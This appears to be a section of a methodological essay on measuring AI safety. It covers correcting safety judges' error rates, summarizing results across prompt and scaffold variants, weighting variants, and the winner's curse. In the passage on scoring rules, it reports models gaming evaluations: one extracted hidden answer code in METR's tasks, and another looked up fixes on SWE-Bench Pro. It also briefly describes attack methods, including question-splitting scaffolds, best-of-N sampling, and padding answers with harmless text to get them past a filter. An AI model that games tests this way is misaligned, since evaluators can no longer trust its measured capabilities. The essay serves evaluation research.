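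The formula can also reveal bad assumptions. A judge with Judge A's error rates flags at least 20% of any large set of answers. If a judge assumed to have these rates flags only 5%, the formula gives a negative rate, so the evaluator knows the assumed error rates don't hold for these answers.

### The two-step rule

Let r(e, m) be the result under elicitation setting e and measurement setting m, and let θ(e) be the true rate under e. Changing m changes r but leaves θ alone. For a claim that covers every setup open to an attacker, the verdict depends on the highest θ(e), and measurement choices matter only because they give imperfect estimates of it. The evaluator should therefore:

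1. Estimate the true rate for each elicitation setting, by correcting each judge's result and averaging the corrected figures. If the judges' error rates are unknown, average the raw results.
2. Take the worst of these estimates.

The table shows an invented example with three scaffolds and four judges. The true harmful-response rates are 2% with no scaffold, 4% with a scaffold that provides tools and 18% with one that splits up questions. All figures are percentages except the judges' sensitivity and specificity, which are in parentheses.

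| Judge | No scaffold | Tools | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.95, 0.80) | 21.5 | 23.0 | 33.5 |
| B (0.60, 0.99) | 2.2 | 3.4 | 11.6 |
| C (0.90, 0.95) | 6.7 | 8.4 | 20.3 |
| D (0.80, 0.90) | 11.4 | 12.8 | 22.6 |
| Average of raw rates | 10.4 | 11.9 | 22.0 |
| Corrected rate | 2.0 | 4.0 | 18.0 |

The maximum of all twelve results is 33.5%, their median is 12.2%, and the two-step rule gives 18%. With a threshold of 25%, the model fails if judged by the maximum, although it does not exceed 18% in any of the three setups. With a threshold of 15%, the model passes if judged by the median, although anyone who uses the splitting scaffold will get harmful answers 18% of the time.

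Without the correction, the two-step rule gives 22%, which is much closer to the truth than 33.5% but still four points too high. This is because averaging removes judges' errors only to the extent that they cancel out, and these four judges produce more false alarms than missed harmful answers.

The correction works perfectly here because the example leaves out sampling error. In a real test, the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If three scaffolds are equally harmful and each estimate has a standard error of 5 points, the highest estimate will be about 4 points above the truth on average. The evaluator can avoid this by rerunning the worst scaffold on new requests and reporting the second result.

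### How often safety judges are wrong

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four judges on 100 answers that people had labeled, 50 as harmful and 50 as harmless. The last column of the table shows what share of a model's answers each judge would label harmful if 20% actually were, based on that judge's error rates.

| Judge | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Reported rate if the true rate is 20% |
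|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 22% | 35% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% | 18% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 12% | 29% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 29% |

An evaluator who took the maximum over these judges would report 35%. ShieldGemma comes closest to the true 20% even though it misses half of the harmful answers. Its false alarms happen to offset most of its misses, which they would not do at a different true rate.

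*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) also reports errors in both directions. On 596 human-labeled answers, a classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful ones, but 16.5% of its flags were false alarms. General chat models used as judges made the opposite error, missing harmful answers.

Judges also react to wording that has nothing to do with safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 judge models pairs of answers that were identical except that one began with an apology, so the correct verdict was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always called the apologetic version safer, while Command R preferred the original by 49 percentage points. Apologies had a smaller effect when the judges compared answers from two different models, changing a model's win rate by at most 15 points. Nine of the 11 judges favored the apology in the first test,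 so averaging all their verdicts would still favor it. Carefully chosen panels of judges agreed better with people and were harder to mislead, but they were still biased.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the bleakest findings. An automated judge had flagged 6,642 answers as harmful, but human labelers agreed in only 22% of cases. The answers came from four models under five kinds of attack. Four other judges graded a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers and did little better than chance. This is strong evidence that judges struggle with doubtful cases. It doesn't show how accurate they are over a whole test, because the sample left out the plain refusals that the first judge had passed, which are usually easy to grade. An evaluator should therefore not put these accuracy figures into the correction formula.

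The same study shows why evaluators have to correct for the judge's errors before taking the maximum. One of the attacks, best-of-N, generates up to 10,000 answers to a request and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm among 100 harmless answers is 63%. Searching for the worst answer therefore partly selects for the judge's mistakes. In one comparison, best-of-N looked like the most successful attack before the researchers corrected for false alarms, but it ranked last afterwards. They suggest collecting several flagged answers to a request before concluding that the model is vulnerable to that request.

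Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. On some requests in the study, the judges were nearly unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels. When all the other judges were wrong about an answer, the remaining one was usually wrong too.

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to early signs of danger to children, such as a request for help in winning a child's trust. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) graded the answers, and the team checked several rules for combining their grades against labels from parents and specialists.

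| Rule | Kappa | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable if any judge flags it | 0.46 | 73.5% |
| Unacceptable if at least two of three flag it | 0.46 | 76.6% |
| Weighted mean of scores from 1 to 5, with a cutoff | 0.55 | 79.6% |
| One parent compared with another | 0.52 | 78.0% |

The any-flag rule takes the maximum over judges, and it was the least accurate of the three rules. The weighted mean had an advantage because the team chose its weights and cutoff to fit the human labels, giving Opus 70% of the weight and Gemini only 5%. The two voting rules differ by only three points of accuracy and have equal kappa. Accuracy counts misses and false alarms equally, so an evaluator who worries more about misses could still prefer the any-flag rule. But that evaluator could instead lower the cutoff for the weighted mean and keep the extra information in the scores.

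Parents agreed with each other only 78% of the time, which limits what any correction can achieve. A correction aligns a judge's results with one group's view of what is harmful, and another group might disagree.

### When a judge's errors depend on the model

The correction assumes that a judge is equally accurate on all the answers it grades. If the judge's errors depend on which model or scaffold produced the answers, the two steps are no longer separate, and the correction can make the results less accurate.

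Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite their test answers as stories, and people confirmed that this didn't change which ones were harmful. The HarmBench classifier then missed 36% of the harmful answers, up from 12%, and flagged 14% of the harmless ones, down from 22%. If a model writes in this style and gives harmful answers 20% of the time, the classifier would flag 24% of its answers. An evaluator who corrected that figure using the error rates from the original answers would get 3%.

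Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) asked Mistral Large to judge two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 12.7 points worse by the judge's raw marks, and 33 points worse after a correction that used the same error rates for both models. The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than guessing.

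Judges may also be more lenient toward models from their own family. In 7,489 individual verdicts, Krishna-Kumar and colleagues found that the odds of a judge calling an answer unacceptable were about 30% lower when the answer came from the judge's own model family. A judge that would otherwise flag 20% of answers would flag about 15%. This barely changed the ranking of models in CAREBench, where failure rates ran from 2.3% to 58%, but a five-point difference could easily change a verdict near a threshold.

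Defenders of the two-step rule can reply that the evaluator should measure the judge's accuracy separately for each model, as epidemiologists do when a medical test works better in one group of people than in another. The same applies to scaffolds that change how a model writes. Since the verdict depends on the worst scaffold, the evaluator can save money by labeling mainly answers from that scaffold and from those with nearly as bad results.

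Fiedler favors a correction called PPI++, which starts with the average of the human labels for a model and adjusts it according to how the judge's marks on all the answers differ from its marks on the labeled ones. If the judge is nearly useless, PPI++ gives the judge's marks almost no weight and relies on the human labels. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the real difference. Fiedler advises evaluators to publish sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and to make weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

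*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a method that limits many biases at once, including favoritism toward a model family. Its theory covers only biases detectable from the available data about the answers.

Human labels cost money, so evaluators will be tempted to reuse old error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this openly. Its judge, GPT-5.4, decides whether points from two reviews of a scientific paper are similar. On 164 labeled pairs, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The researchers applied these figures to 65,704 pairs. They state that the labeled set contained no pairs of human reviews, so the error rates might not hold for those.

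The objection therefore limits the correction, but it does not justify taking the maximum over judges, because a judge that is too lenient toward one model can distort the maximum too. If nobody can find a judge that works on a model's answers, people have to grade those answers.

### Choices that are hard to classify

An evaluator can classify a pipeline choice by asking whether someone who wants the harmful result could make the same choice and benefit from it. For some choices, the answer is partly yes.

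Gringras found that measured safety depends on whether the questions are multiple-choice or open-ended. This looks like an elicitation choice, because the format changes what the model does and a user could choose either one. The open format fits a claim about attackers better, because someone who wants instructions for an attack will ask an open question. Writing four plausible options would require already knowing most of the answer. How the software extracts and grades the answer is a measurement choice in both formats, and the evaluator should check it for errors.

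**Time and memory.** Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) shows one setting changing from a measurement choice into an elicitation choice. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same programming tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, under six computing resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, and the most generous had no limit. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

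Between the strictest setting and three times the recommended resources, crashes and similar errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate didn't change significantly, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4 points, because the model could use methods that need a lot of memory. In one task, some models began by installing a large set of data science tools and ran out of memory before writing any code.

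An evaluator should treat crashes as a fault in the test and remove them. Extra memory that lets the model solve more tasks is an elicitation choice, and the evaluator should allow as much as the attacker in question could afford. Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopts Anthropic's approach by first running tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that don't affect the scores.

More resources can't make up for faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another programming test, are broken. If a broken task rejects correct solutions, even the score from the best scaffold is too low.

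METR (2026) had to decide how to score OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it cheated on software tasks, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. METR was measuring the model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours) when METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. The two higher estimates are especially uncertain because only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

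The scoring rule is a measurement choice because it doesn't change what the model did. But averaging the three figures would make little sense, because they measure different things. Cheating by copying a hidden answer is no evidence against the claim that the model can't complete long software projects, but it is evidence against the claim that the model can't find and exploit weaknesses in the systems around it.

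Even for the first claim, counting every cheating attempt as a failure can make a model look much less capable than it is. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix rather than working it out in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-Bench Pro. Counting those as failures would have cut its score from 87.1% to about 32%. When Cursor blocked access to the answers and reran the test, the model scored 73.0%, so it could solve many of the tasks without cheating. Closing the loophole and repeating the test is better than any rule for scoring the old attempts. METR suspects that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, in which case the cheating rate would depend partly on the evaluator's elicitation choices.

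Developers sometimes use the same kind of classifier to grade tests and to block harmful answers in a live product. Eiras and colleagues added harmless text before and after each answer, and WildGuard then failed to flag any of the harmful ones. If WildGuard only grades a test, this is a measurement error that people can find by reading the answers. But if it also filters the product's answers, an attacker can get harmful answers past it by making the model add such text. The evaluator should then count the filter's mistakes in full when looking for the worst case, because they are part of the safeguard's true performance.

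## Which pipeline variants count, and how much weight each gets

The two-step rule takes the worst result over a list of prompts and scaffolds, so somebody has to decide what goes on the list. The other summary rules need one too. Adding one odd variant can change the maximum, and adding many near-copies of an ordinary variant can change the median, the mean or the share of variants above a threshold.

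### How nine rewordings can change a verdict

Suppose five different prompts give harmful-response rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 20%, and a model fails if its summary rate is above 10%. The table shows what happens if the evaluator adds nine rewordings of one prompt, each with the same result as the original, or one odd prompt with a rate of 60%. All figures are percentages.

| Variants | Median | Mean | Maximum | Share above 10% |
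|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five prompts | 6 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Plus nine rewordings of the 20% prompt | 20 | 15.7 | 20 | 71 |
| Plus nine rewordings of the 2% prompt | 2 | 4.1 | 20 | 7 |
| Plus one odd prompt at 60% | 7 | 16.7 | 60 | 33 |

Adding nine more versions of the harshest prompt raises the median from 6% to 20%, and the model fails, while adding nine more versions of the mildest lowers the median to 2%. The evaluator learns nothing new about the model from either change. The maximum stays at 20% in both cases, but adding the odd prompt triples it to 60%.

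The evaluator can keep multiple versions of one prompt from dominating the median by grouping prompts into families and giving each family the same total weight. Each of the ten versions of one prompt then gets 1/50 of the total weight instead of 1/14. To find the weighted median, the evaluator sorts the results and adds up their weights until the total reaches half, which again gives 6%.

This works only if the evaluator can tell which prompts are near-copies. Similar wording is a poor guide, as Zhang's reworded judge instructions showed.

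### Equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain choices

Psychologists have a more careful way to decide what belongs together. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, ask whether researchers have reason, before seeing any results, to expect the options at each step to give the same answer. They sort choices into three types:

- **Equivalent.** The options measure the same thing about equally well and with similar precision. Researchers can pool the results freely, because any differences should come from chance or quirks of the data.
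- **Non-equivalent.** Some options are clearly better than others, or the options answer different questions. Researchers should drop the worse options, or analyze the different questions separately.
- **Uncertain.** Researchers can't tell whether the options are equivalent, or suspect that they differ but don't know which is better. They should run each option separately and look into why the results differ.

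In an AI safety test, two judges are not equivalent if one misses half of the harmful answers and the other misses few. A variant with 50 test items is much less precise than one with 5,000. Plain requests test how a model behaves with ordinary users, while jailbreaks test how it behaves with attackers. Saraceno and Calcagnì likewise require every variant in a multiverse to estimate the same quantity, because otherwise two results may differ only because they measure different things.

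Del Giudice and Gangestad used a simulation to show why researchers should pool only equivalent options. They generated data on 300 imaginary people in whom inflammation raises depression, with a true effect of 0.20 on a standardized scale. An analyst who doesn't know this could measure inflammation in 19 ways from four biological markers, adjust for any of 16 combinations of other variables, and treat extreme values in four ways, which makes 1,216 possible analyses. Their median effect was 0.01 and only 27% were statistically significant, so an analyst who relied on the median would conclude that inflammation has almost no effect.

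They then judged two ways of combining the markers and three cutoffs for extreme values to be close enough to count as equivalent, which gave six analyses. Whether to adjust for fatigue was uncertain. In the simulated data, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, so adjusting for it distorts the estimate. But an analyst could reasonably believe that inflammation causes fatigue and fatigue causes depression, and adjusting would then be correct for this question. The six analyses without fatigue gave effects between 0.14 and 0.16, all significant. These fall short of 0.20 because the markers measure inflammation imperfectly. The six with fatigue gave effects between −0.04 and 0.01, none significant. Pooling all twelve would give an average of about 0.065, which is far from both sets of results.

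If a pipeline involves five choices with two options each, and only one option in each choice is sound, then 31 of the 32 variants contain at least one unsound option, so the median of all 32 mostly describes faulty tests.

Short and colleagues call a variant *defensible* if a reviewer would accept it as the only analysis in a study, even if it isn't equivalent to the others. Evaluators should judge whole variants this way as well as single options, since two reasonable options may not work together. For example, a limit of 20 words is harmless in a multiple-choice test but would cut off most open-ended answers. Short and colleagues would keep all defensible variants if the aim is to learn why published results disagree, and only the equivalent ones if the aim is to test a single claim.

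They also suggest checking equivalence with data, by keeping variants whose results on some criterion are similar enough. In a safety test, that criterion must not be the harmful-response rate itself, because the evaluator would then throw out variants simply for disagreeing with the others. Del Giudice and Gangestad avoided this mistake. When they doubted one of their four markers, they compared it with the other markers rather than with depression, the outcome they were trying to explain.

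Rohrer and colleagues find these distinctions sensible in theory but doubt that they will settle many disputes. They expect uncertain choices to be common, and point out that a researcher could call options equivalent because the pooled result is convenient. Even honest researchers may end up with different multiverses. Sorting the options is still useful because evaluators have to give a reason for each inclusion, which others can challenge.

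### Multiple-choice and open-ended answers

Gringras's experiment on answer formats shows how much a non-equivalent choice can affect results. Five models each answered 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, both directly and through the map-reduce scaffold, giving 4,400 answers. The table gives the percentage of safe answers for the first three tests and of correct answers for the last two.

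| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 83.0 | 99.2 | +16.2 |
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

About half of the bias questions (32 of 60) don't give enough information to answer, and the safe response is to say so. These questions account for 76% of the gap on bias. Gringras argues that the multiple-choice format suppresses this response. That explanation is incomplete, because the multiple-choice version offers "unknown" as an option. Still, models evidently volunteered that they couldn't tell more often than they selected "unknown".

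The multiple-choice version of the sycophancy test lists the user's opinion as an answer, which may make it easier to agree with. On the general knowledge test, the options help because a model may recognize a correct answer that it could not recall. All the model's errors in the open-ended version of that test were confident wrong answers, not refusals.

The format also affects which model looks best. GPT-5.2 resists sycophancy better than Claude Opus 4.6 in multiple choice (57.1% against 42.1%), but Opus does better in open-ended answers (75.0% against 60.0%). On bias, the five models score between 78.3% and 86.7% in multiple choice and at least 97.5% in open-ended answers.

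Grading errors on the open-ended answers could account for part of these gaps. An expert checked 30 graded items and found none graded too leniently, but a grader with an error rate of almost 10% could pass that check by chance. A second AI judge was about 4 points stricter on a sample of 200. Errors of this size could explain most of the gap on truthfulness, but not all of the much larger gaps on bias and sycophancy. General leniency toward open-ended answers should also have raised the scores on facts about AI, which hardly changed.

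When Gringras held the question format constant, the map-reduce scaffold typically changed scores by less than 2 points. Pipelines with and without this scaffold therefore look nearly equivalent on average, provided the format stays the same. This may not hold for every model. In a separate test, Gringras passed the answer options to every step of the scaffold, which recovered 89% of the lost safety for Claude Opus 4.6 but only 40% for GPT-5.2.

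### Which format fits which claim

Gringras considers both formats valid for different uses. Multiple choice resembles a system that picks from fixed options, such as sorting messages into categories or selecting a tool, while open-ended questions are closer to conversation. A developer who claims a chatbot doesn't stereotype people in conversation should therefore rely on the 99.2%. If the same model will choose between named job applicants, the 83.0% is more relevant.

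In tests for a dangerous capability, open-ended questions are usually closer than multiple choice to how attackers would use a model, but multiple choice could represent an expert who has narrowed a problem to a few options and wants the model to pick one.

Averaging the two bias scores gives 91.1%, which describes neither the chatbot nor the hiring tool. Taking the worse score could make the verdict on a chatbot depend on a format its users may never encounter. Multiple choice gave the lower safety score on bias and the higher score on general knowledge. If dangerous knowledge behaves like general knowledge, a worst-case evaluator would use multiple choice for both bias and dangerous knowledge. The evaluator should choose the format that fits the claim before applying any summary rule, and report the other format separately. Gringras recommends publishing results from both formats and notes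 that no major evaluation standard requires this.

### Four grounds for giving variants different weights

Often several variants fit a claim, but some fit better than others. The evaluator can then weight each variant by how well it fits, instead of just including or excluding it.

An evaluator can give more weight to judges that agree more often with careful human graders. CAREBench weights its three judge models this way. But a useless judge can have high overall agreement. If 5% of the labeled answers are harmful, a judge that never flags anything agrees with 95% of the labels. Measuring sensitivity and specificity separately avoids this problem, but an evaluator who has those figures can correct each judge's result and usually doesn't need to weight the judges. Human labels also don't help decide how much weight to give a prompt or scaffold.

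**Closeness to deployment.** Weighting each setup by its share of real use suits a claim about everyday harm, but a rare setup can cause most of the serious harm while getting almost no weight. If one request in 10,000 comes through a scaffold that makes the model answer everything, that scaffold adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the mean. Before release, the developer also has to guess how people will use the product.

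**Cost and likelihood of use by an attacker.** The evaluator can leave out setups that the relevant attackers couldn't afford, and weight the rest by how likely attackers are to use them. But with enough attackers, somebody will probably find a method that each of them is unlikely to find. If 1,000 attackers each have an independent 0.1% chance of discovering a jailbreak, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Since others can then copy it, a weight of 0.1% would be far too low. High cost is therefore a better reason to leave out a setup than a low chance that any one attacker will discover it.

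**Predictive fit.** Statisticians can also favor models that predict data well. Riha, Siccha and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Bayesian modelling workflows with iterative filtering for multiverse analysis*, note that from a Bayesian point of view, a multiverse without weights amounts to giving every model the same weight in advance. They propose to filter the models using evidence. One of their measures is how much probability a model gives to data it has not seen, which statisticians often estimate as

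Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ),

where yᵢ is one observation and y₋ᵢ is all the others. Riha and colleagues remove models that predict clearly worse than the rest or generate data unlike the real data. If a promising model has computational problems, they try to repair it and then test it again. They argue that people can agree on criteria like these more easily than on a list of justified models.

A related method, *stacking*, keeps all the models and chooses the weights that make their combined predictions as good as possible. The weights wₖ cannot be negative and must add up to 1, and stacking maximizes

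Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ pₖ(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ).

Stacking gives ten exact copies of a model no more total weight than it would give one, because the extra copies can't improve the combined prediction. It therefore handles the nine rewordings without anyone having to decide which prompts are copies.

To use either method for a safety test, the evaluator needs an outcome for the pipelines to predict, such as the rate of harmful answers after release. A company can measure that rate for everyday misuse, but catastrophes are too rare to provide enough data.

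A model that predicts well may still estimate the wrong quantity. In the inflammation study, fatigue correlates with depression at 0.65, so an analysis that includes fatigue will predict depression much better. But that analysis wrongly puts the effect of inflammation near zero. Riha and colleagues therefore apply their filter only after researchers have considered which models make causal sense.

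### How the IPCC handled climate models that ran too hot

Climate scientists have had to decide how much weight to give models that looked implausible. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, used to treat all the major climate models as equally valid, an approach called "model democracy". This gave reasonable results while the models' spread agreed with other evidence.

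Many of the new climate models used for the IPCC's sixth assessment projected more warming than other evidence supported. A model's sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), 18% of the new models had a sensitivity above 5°C. The IPCC considered 2.5 to 4°C likely, based on past temperatures, ancient climates and the physics of the climate.

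The IPCC therefore stopped relying on the plain average. It combined three studies, which weighted the models by how well they matched past temperatures, with a simpler model tuned to the best estimate of sensitivity. The resulting projections for 2100 were 0.2 to 0.7°C lower than the plain average, depending on future emissions. In the *Nature* comment *Climate simulations* (2022), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues urged other researchers to do the same. They also found a simpler method that gives nearly the same global projections. This method leaves out models whose shorter-term response to carbon dioxide is outside the likely range, which removes about 40% of them.

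Hausfather and colleagues recommended using the screened set to estimate likely outcomes and keeping the hot models for studying unlikely but severe ones. An AI evaluator could similarly use a weighted average to predict ordinary harm and still test unusual setups for extreme results.

They also suggested a method that keeps every model. Researchers can ask what the world would be like at 2°C of warming, and take each model's answer from whenever it reaches that level. How soon the world will reach 2°C is a separate question. An AI evaluator can likewise report the harmful-response rate for each scaffold and separately estimate how likely attackers are to have that scaffold, so that people who disagree about attackers can still agree on the test results.

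Other climate scientists objected to the screening in *Nature* a few months later (Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues, *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*, 2022). WMO's *Impact studies should include high-sensitivity climate models* (2024) describes a study with a similar message, that how much a model warms globally is not always a good guide to how well it predicts regional changes.

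Newer evidence also challenges the weights. Myhre, Hodnebrog and Loeb (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, found that models with low sensitivity fail to reproduce how quickly the Earth's surplus of incoming over outgoing energy grew from 2001 to 2023. IntelliNews' *The world is on track to warm 25% more* reports that natural variability held down warming between 1981 and 2014, the period earlier studies used to grade the models. This would partly explain why the hot models looked wrong.

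Weights based on past performance can look objective and still push every estimate in the same direction. In AI safety, an evaluator who weighted pipelines by how well they predicted misuse in years when few attackers used scaffolds would give too much weight to pipelines without scaffolds.

### The break-even weight

If the weights can change the verdict, whoever sets them can choose the verdict. An evaluator can measure this influence by calculating how much weight the doubtful variants would need to change the verdict.

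Suppose the evaluator divides the variants into a plausible group and an implausible one, for example because few people would use the setups in the second group. If the implausible group has a total weight of w, the weighted mean is

(1 − w) × plausible mean + w × implausible mean.

Setting this equal to the threshold and solving for w gives the break-even weight:

w = (threshold − plausible mean) / (implausible mean − plausible mean).

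In a hypothetical case, the mean harmful-response rate is 4% across the plausible variants and 40% across the implausible ones, and a model passes if its weighted mean is below 10%. The break-even weight is (10 − 4) / (40 − 4) = 16.7%, so the model passes if the implausible variants together get less than that. Two people who would give them 2% and 12% of the weight would both pass the model, even though they disagree about the weights.

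Weighting every variant equally is also a choice of weights. With five plausible variants and one implausible one, the implausible variant gets a sixth of the weight and the mean is exactly 10%. If the evaluator adds a copy of the implausible variant, the mean rises to 14.3% and the model fails.

Sometimes the evaluator can compare the break-even weight with the mix of tasks in real use. On Gringras's bias questions, 0.8% of open-ended answers and 17.0% of multiple-choice answers were unsafe. With an invented threshold of 5%, the break-even weight for multiple choice is 4.2 / 16.2, or 26%. If the test questions resemble the product's real work, the model passes when less than about a quarter of that work involves choosing from fixed options. A company can check that share in its records.

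The break-even weight is only as precise as the results used to calculate it. If the plausible mean in the first example could be from 2% to 6%, the break-even weight could be from 21% down to 12%, and the evaluator should report that range.

It also depends on the summary rule. Suppose every plausible variant is below the threshold and every implausible one is above it. The model fails under the weighted median if the implausible variants have more than half of the weight. It fails under the 95th percentile, the right summary when underestimating is 19 times as bad as overestimating, if they have more than 5%. It fails under the maximum if the evaluator includes even one of them. The weights don't matter for a claim about attackers who can choose their setup, because the evaluator then has to decide only whether those attackers could use the 40% setup.

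### Fixing the weights in advance

Short and colleagues advise researchers to preregister a multiverse analysis, including the reasons for keeping or rejecting each option and the plan for summarizing the results. A developer could similarly publish its variants, prompt families, weights and threshold before testing a model, so that readers could tell if it later reduced the weight of a variant that produced a bad result.

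The developer could still use its experience with earlier models to choose favorable weights, just as it could use that experience to choose a favorable pipeline when a single one is fixed in advance. An outside evaluator or regulator could set the weights instead, or the developer could commit to using the same weights for several generations of models.

Fixed weights can also become outdated, for instance when someone publishes a new jailbreak a week before the test. The developer can prepare for this by registering a rule for adding variants, such as including every public attack that costs less than a stated amount. If the rule adds a variant, the developer should report the verdict with and without it.

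Critics can also use the break-even weight to see how far their weighting must differ from the developer's to overturn the verdict. If the developer gives the implausible variants 5% of the weight and the break-even weight is 16.7%, a critic has to argue that those variants deserve more than three times as much.

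## When a cautious summary stops telling models apart

An evaluator who takes the maximum avoids arguments about weights, but the maximum never falls as variants are added. With enough variants, every model might fail, as all 50 agents did in the contests that Zou described. A developer whose models all fail can't tell from the verdict which one is safest, or whether a new safeguard helped. Critics of worst-case summaries also say that noise inflates the maximum, that cautious choices compound, and that false alarms have downsides a worst-case rule largely leaves out.

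### How noise raises the maximum

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests under every variant. An evaluator who tests each variant on 100 new requests will still get results that vary, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If this noise follows a bell curve, the highest result depends on the number of variants as follows.

| Variants tested | Average highest result | Chance that the highest exceeds 15% |
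|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 5% |
| 12 | 14.9% | 44% |
| 100 | 17.5% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 19.7% | Almost 100% |

The model is the same in every row. With a threshold of 15%, a developer who tests one variant has a 95% chance of passing, while a developer who tests a hundred will almost certainly fail. Testing more variants makes the model look worse, so a developer who wants to pass has a reason to test fewer.

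The maximum can still rank models correctly if they are all tested in the same way. With 1,000 variants and the same noise, a model with a true rate of 8% would score about 17.7% on average, 2 points below a model with a true rate of 10%. Both would fail a 15% threshold, so the verdict would hide the difference between them. If the evaluator tests the safer model under 1,000 variants and the other under only 12, they would score about 17.7% and 14.9% on average, and the safer model would wrongly rank as less safe.

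These figures assume that each variant's noise is independent. If the evaluator reuses the same 100 requests for every variant, an unusually provocative set raises all the results together, so noise inflates the maximum less.

Real differences between variants also raise the maximum. When attackers can choose among the variants, that rise is useful information, because the hundredth scaffold may be more dangerous than the first 99. The evaluator wants to remove the part of the rise caused by noise and keep the part caused by real differences. A regulator can also remove the incentive to test less by requiring every developer to run the same number of variants with the same number of requests.

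Benchmark rankings suffer from the same problem, which statisticians call the *winner's curse*. The term comes from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, found that luck inflated the top score on 14 public benchmarks by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test with 500 tasks and 173 entries, two entries tied for first at 79.2%, and the team attributes 0.9 points of that score to luck. The record on that test rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

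Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation by repeating the competition on random samples of the tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, they draw 268 tasks with replacement, find the winner, and calculate how far its score on the sample exceeds its score on all 500 tasks. They average this excess over 5,000 samples and multiply it by √(268/500), because small samples are noisier than the full test. An evaluator could apply the same correction to the highest score among many pipeline variants.

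More requests per variant also help, since the inflation shrinks with the square root of their number. In the example with a 10% rate, keeping the inflation down to 1 point takes about 2,400 requests per variant with 12 variants, and about 9,500 with 1,000 variants, or 9.5 million answers in total.

### Choosing on one half and measuring on the other

A simpler fix is to split the requests randomly in half, choose the worst variant on one half and report its rate on the other. A variant that was worst by luck on the first half will probably not be as unlucky on the second. Xu and colleagues checked their own correction this way. The winner's score on the half used to select it differed from its score on the other half by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it.

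Choosing the worst variant on one part of the data and measuring it on another underestimates the true maximum on average whenever there is some chance of choosing a variant that isn't truly the worst. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) analyzes this bias and shows that no method is unbiased in every case.

Splitting the data can produce an underestimate larger than the overestimate it replaces. Suppose that eleven variants have a true rate of 10% and a twelfth has 16%, with noise of 3 points on the full data and 4.2 points on each half. The plain maximum averages 16.9%, which is 0.9 points too high. The split averages 12.7%, which is 3.3 points too low, because the 16% variant scores highest on the first half only 44% of the time. Van Hasselt cites a test of a classifier on an artificial problem where the true error rate was 50%. Taking the best-looking setting gave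 an estimate of 41.7%, and a method based on splitting gave 54.2%.

*Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) explains that swapping the roles of the halves and averaging the two answers makes the estimate less variable. The averaged estimate still tends to be too low.

When assessing how dangerous a model is, an evaluator should worry more about underestimating the danger than overestimating it. The evaluator can account for this by using both the plain maximum and the held-out rate. If even the plain maximum is below the threshold, the model passes, since noise tends to push that figure up. If the held-out rate is above the threshold, the model fails, since the split tends to push that figure down. If the threshold lies between them, the evaluator should test each of the few worst variants on many new requests. Both figures still contain ordinary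 sampling error, so a result very close to the threshold also needs more testing.

### Caution at several steps

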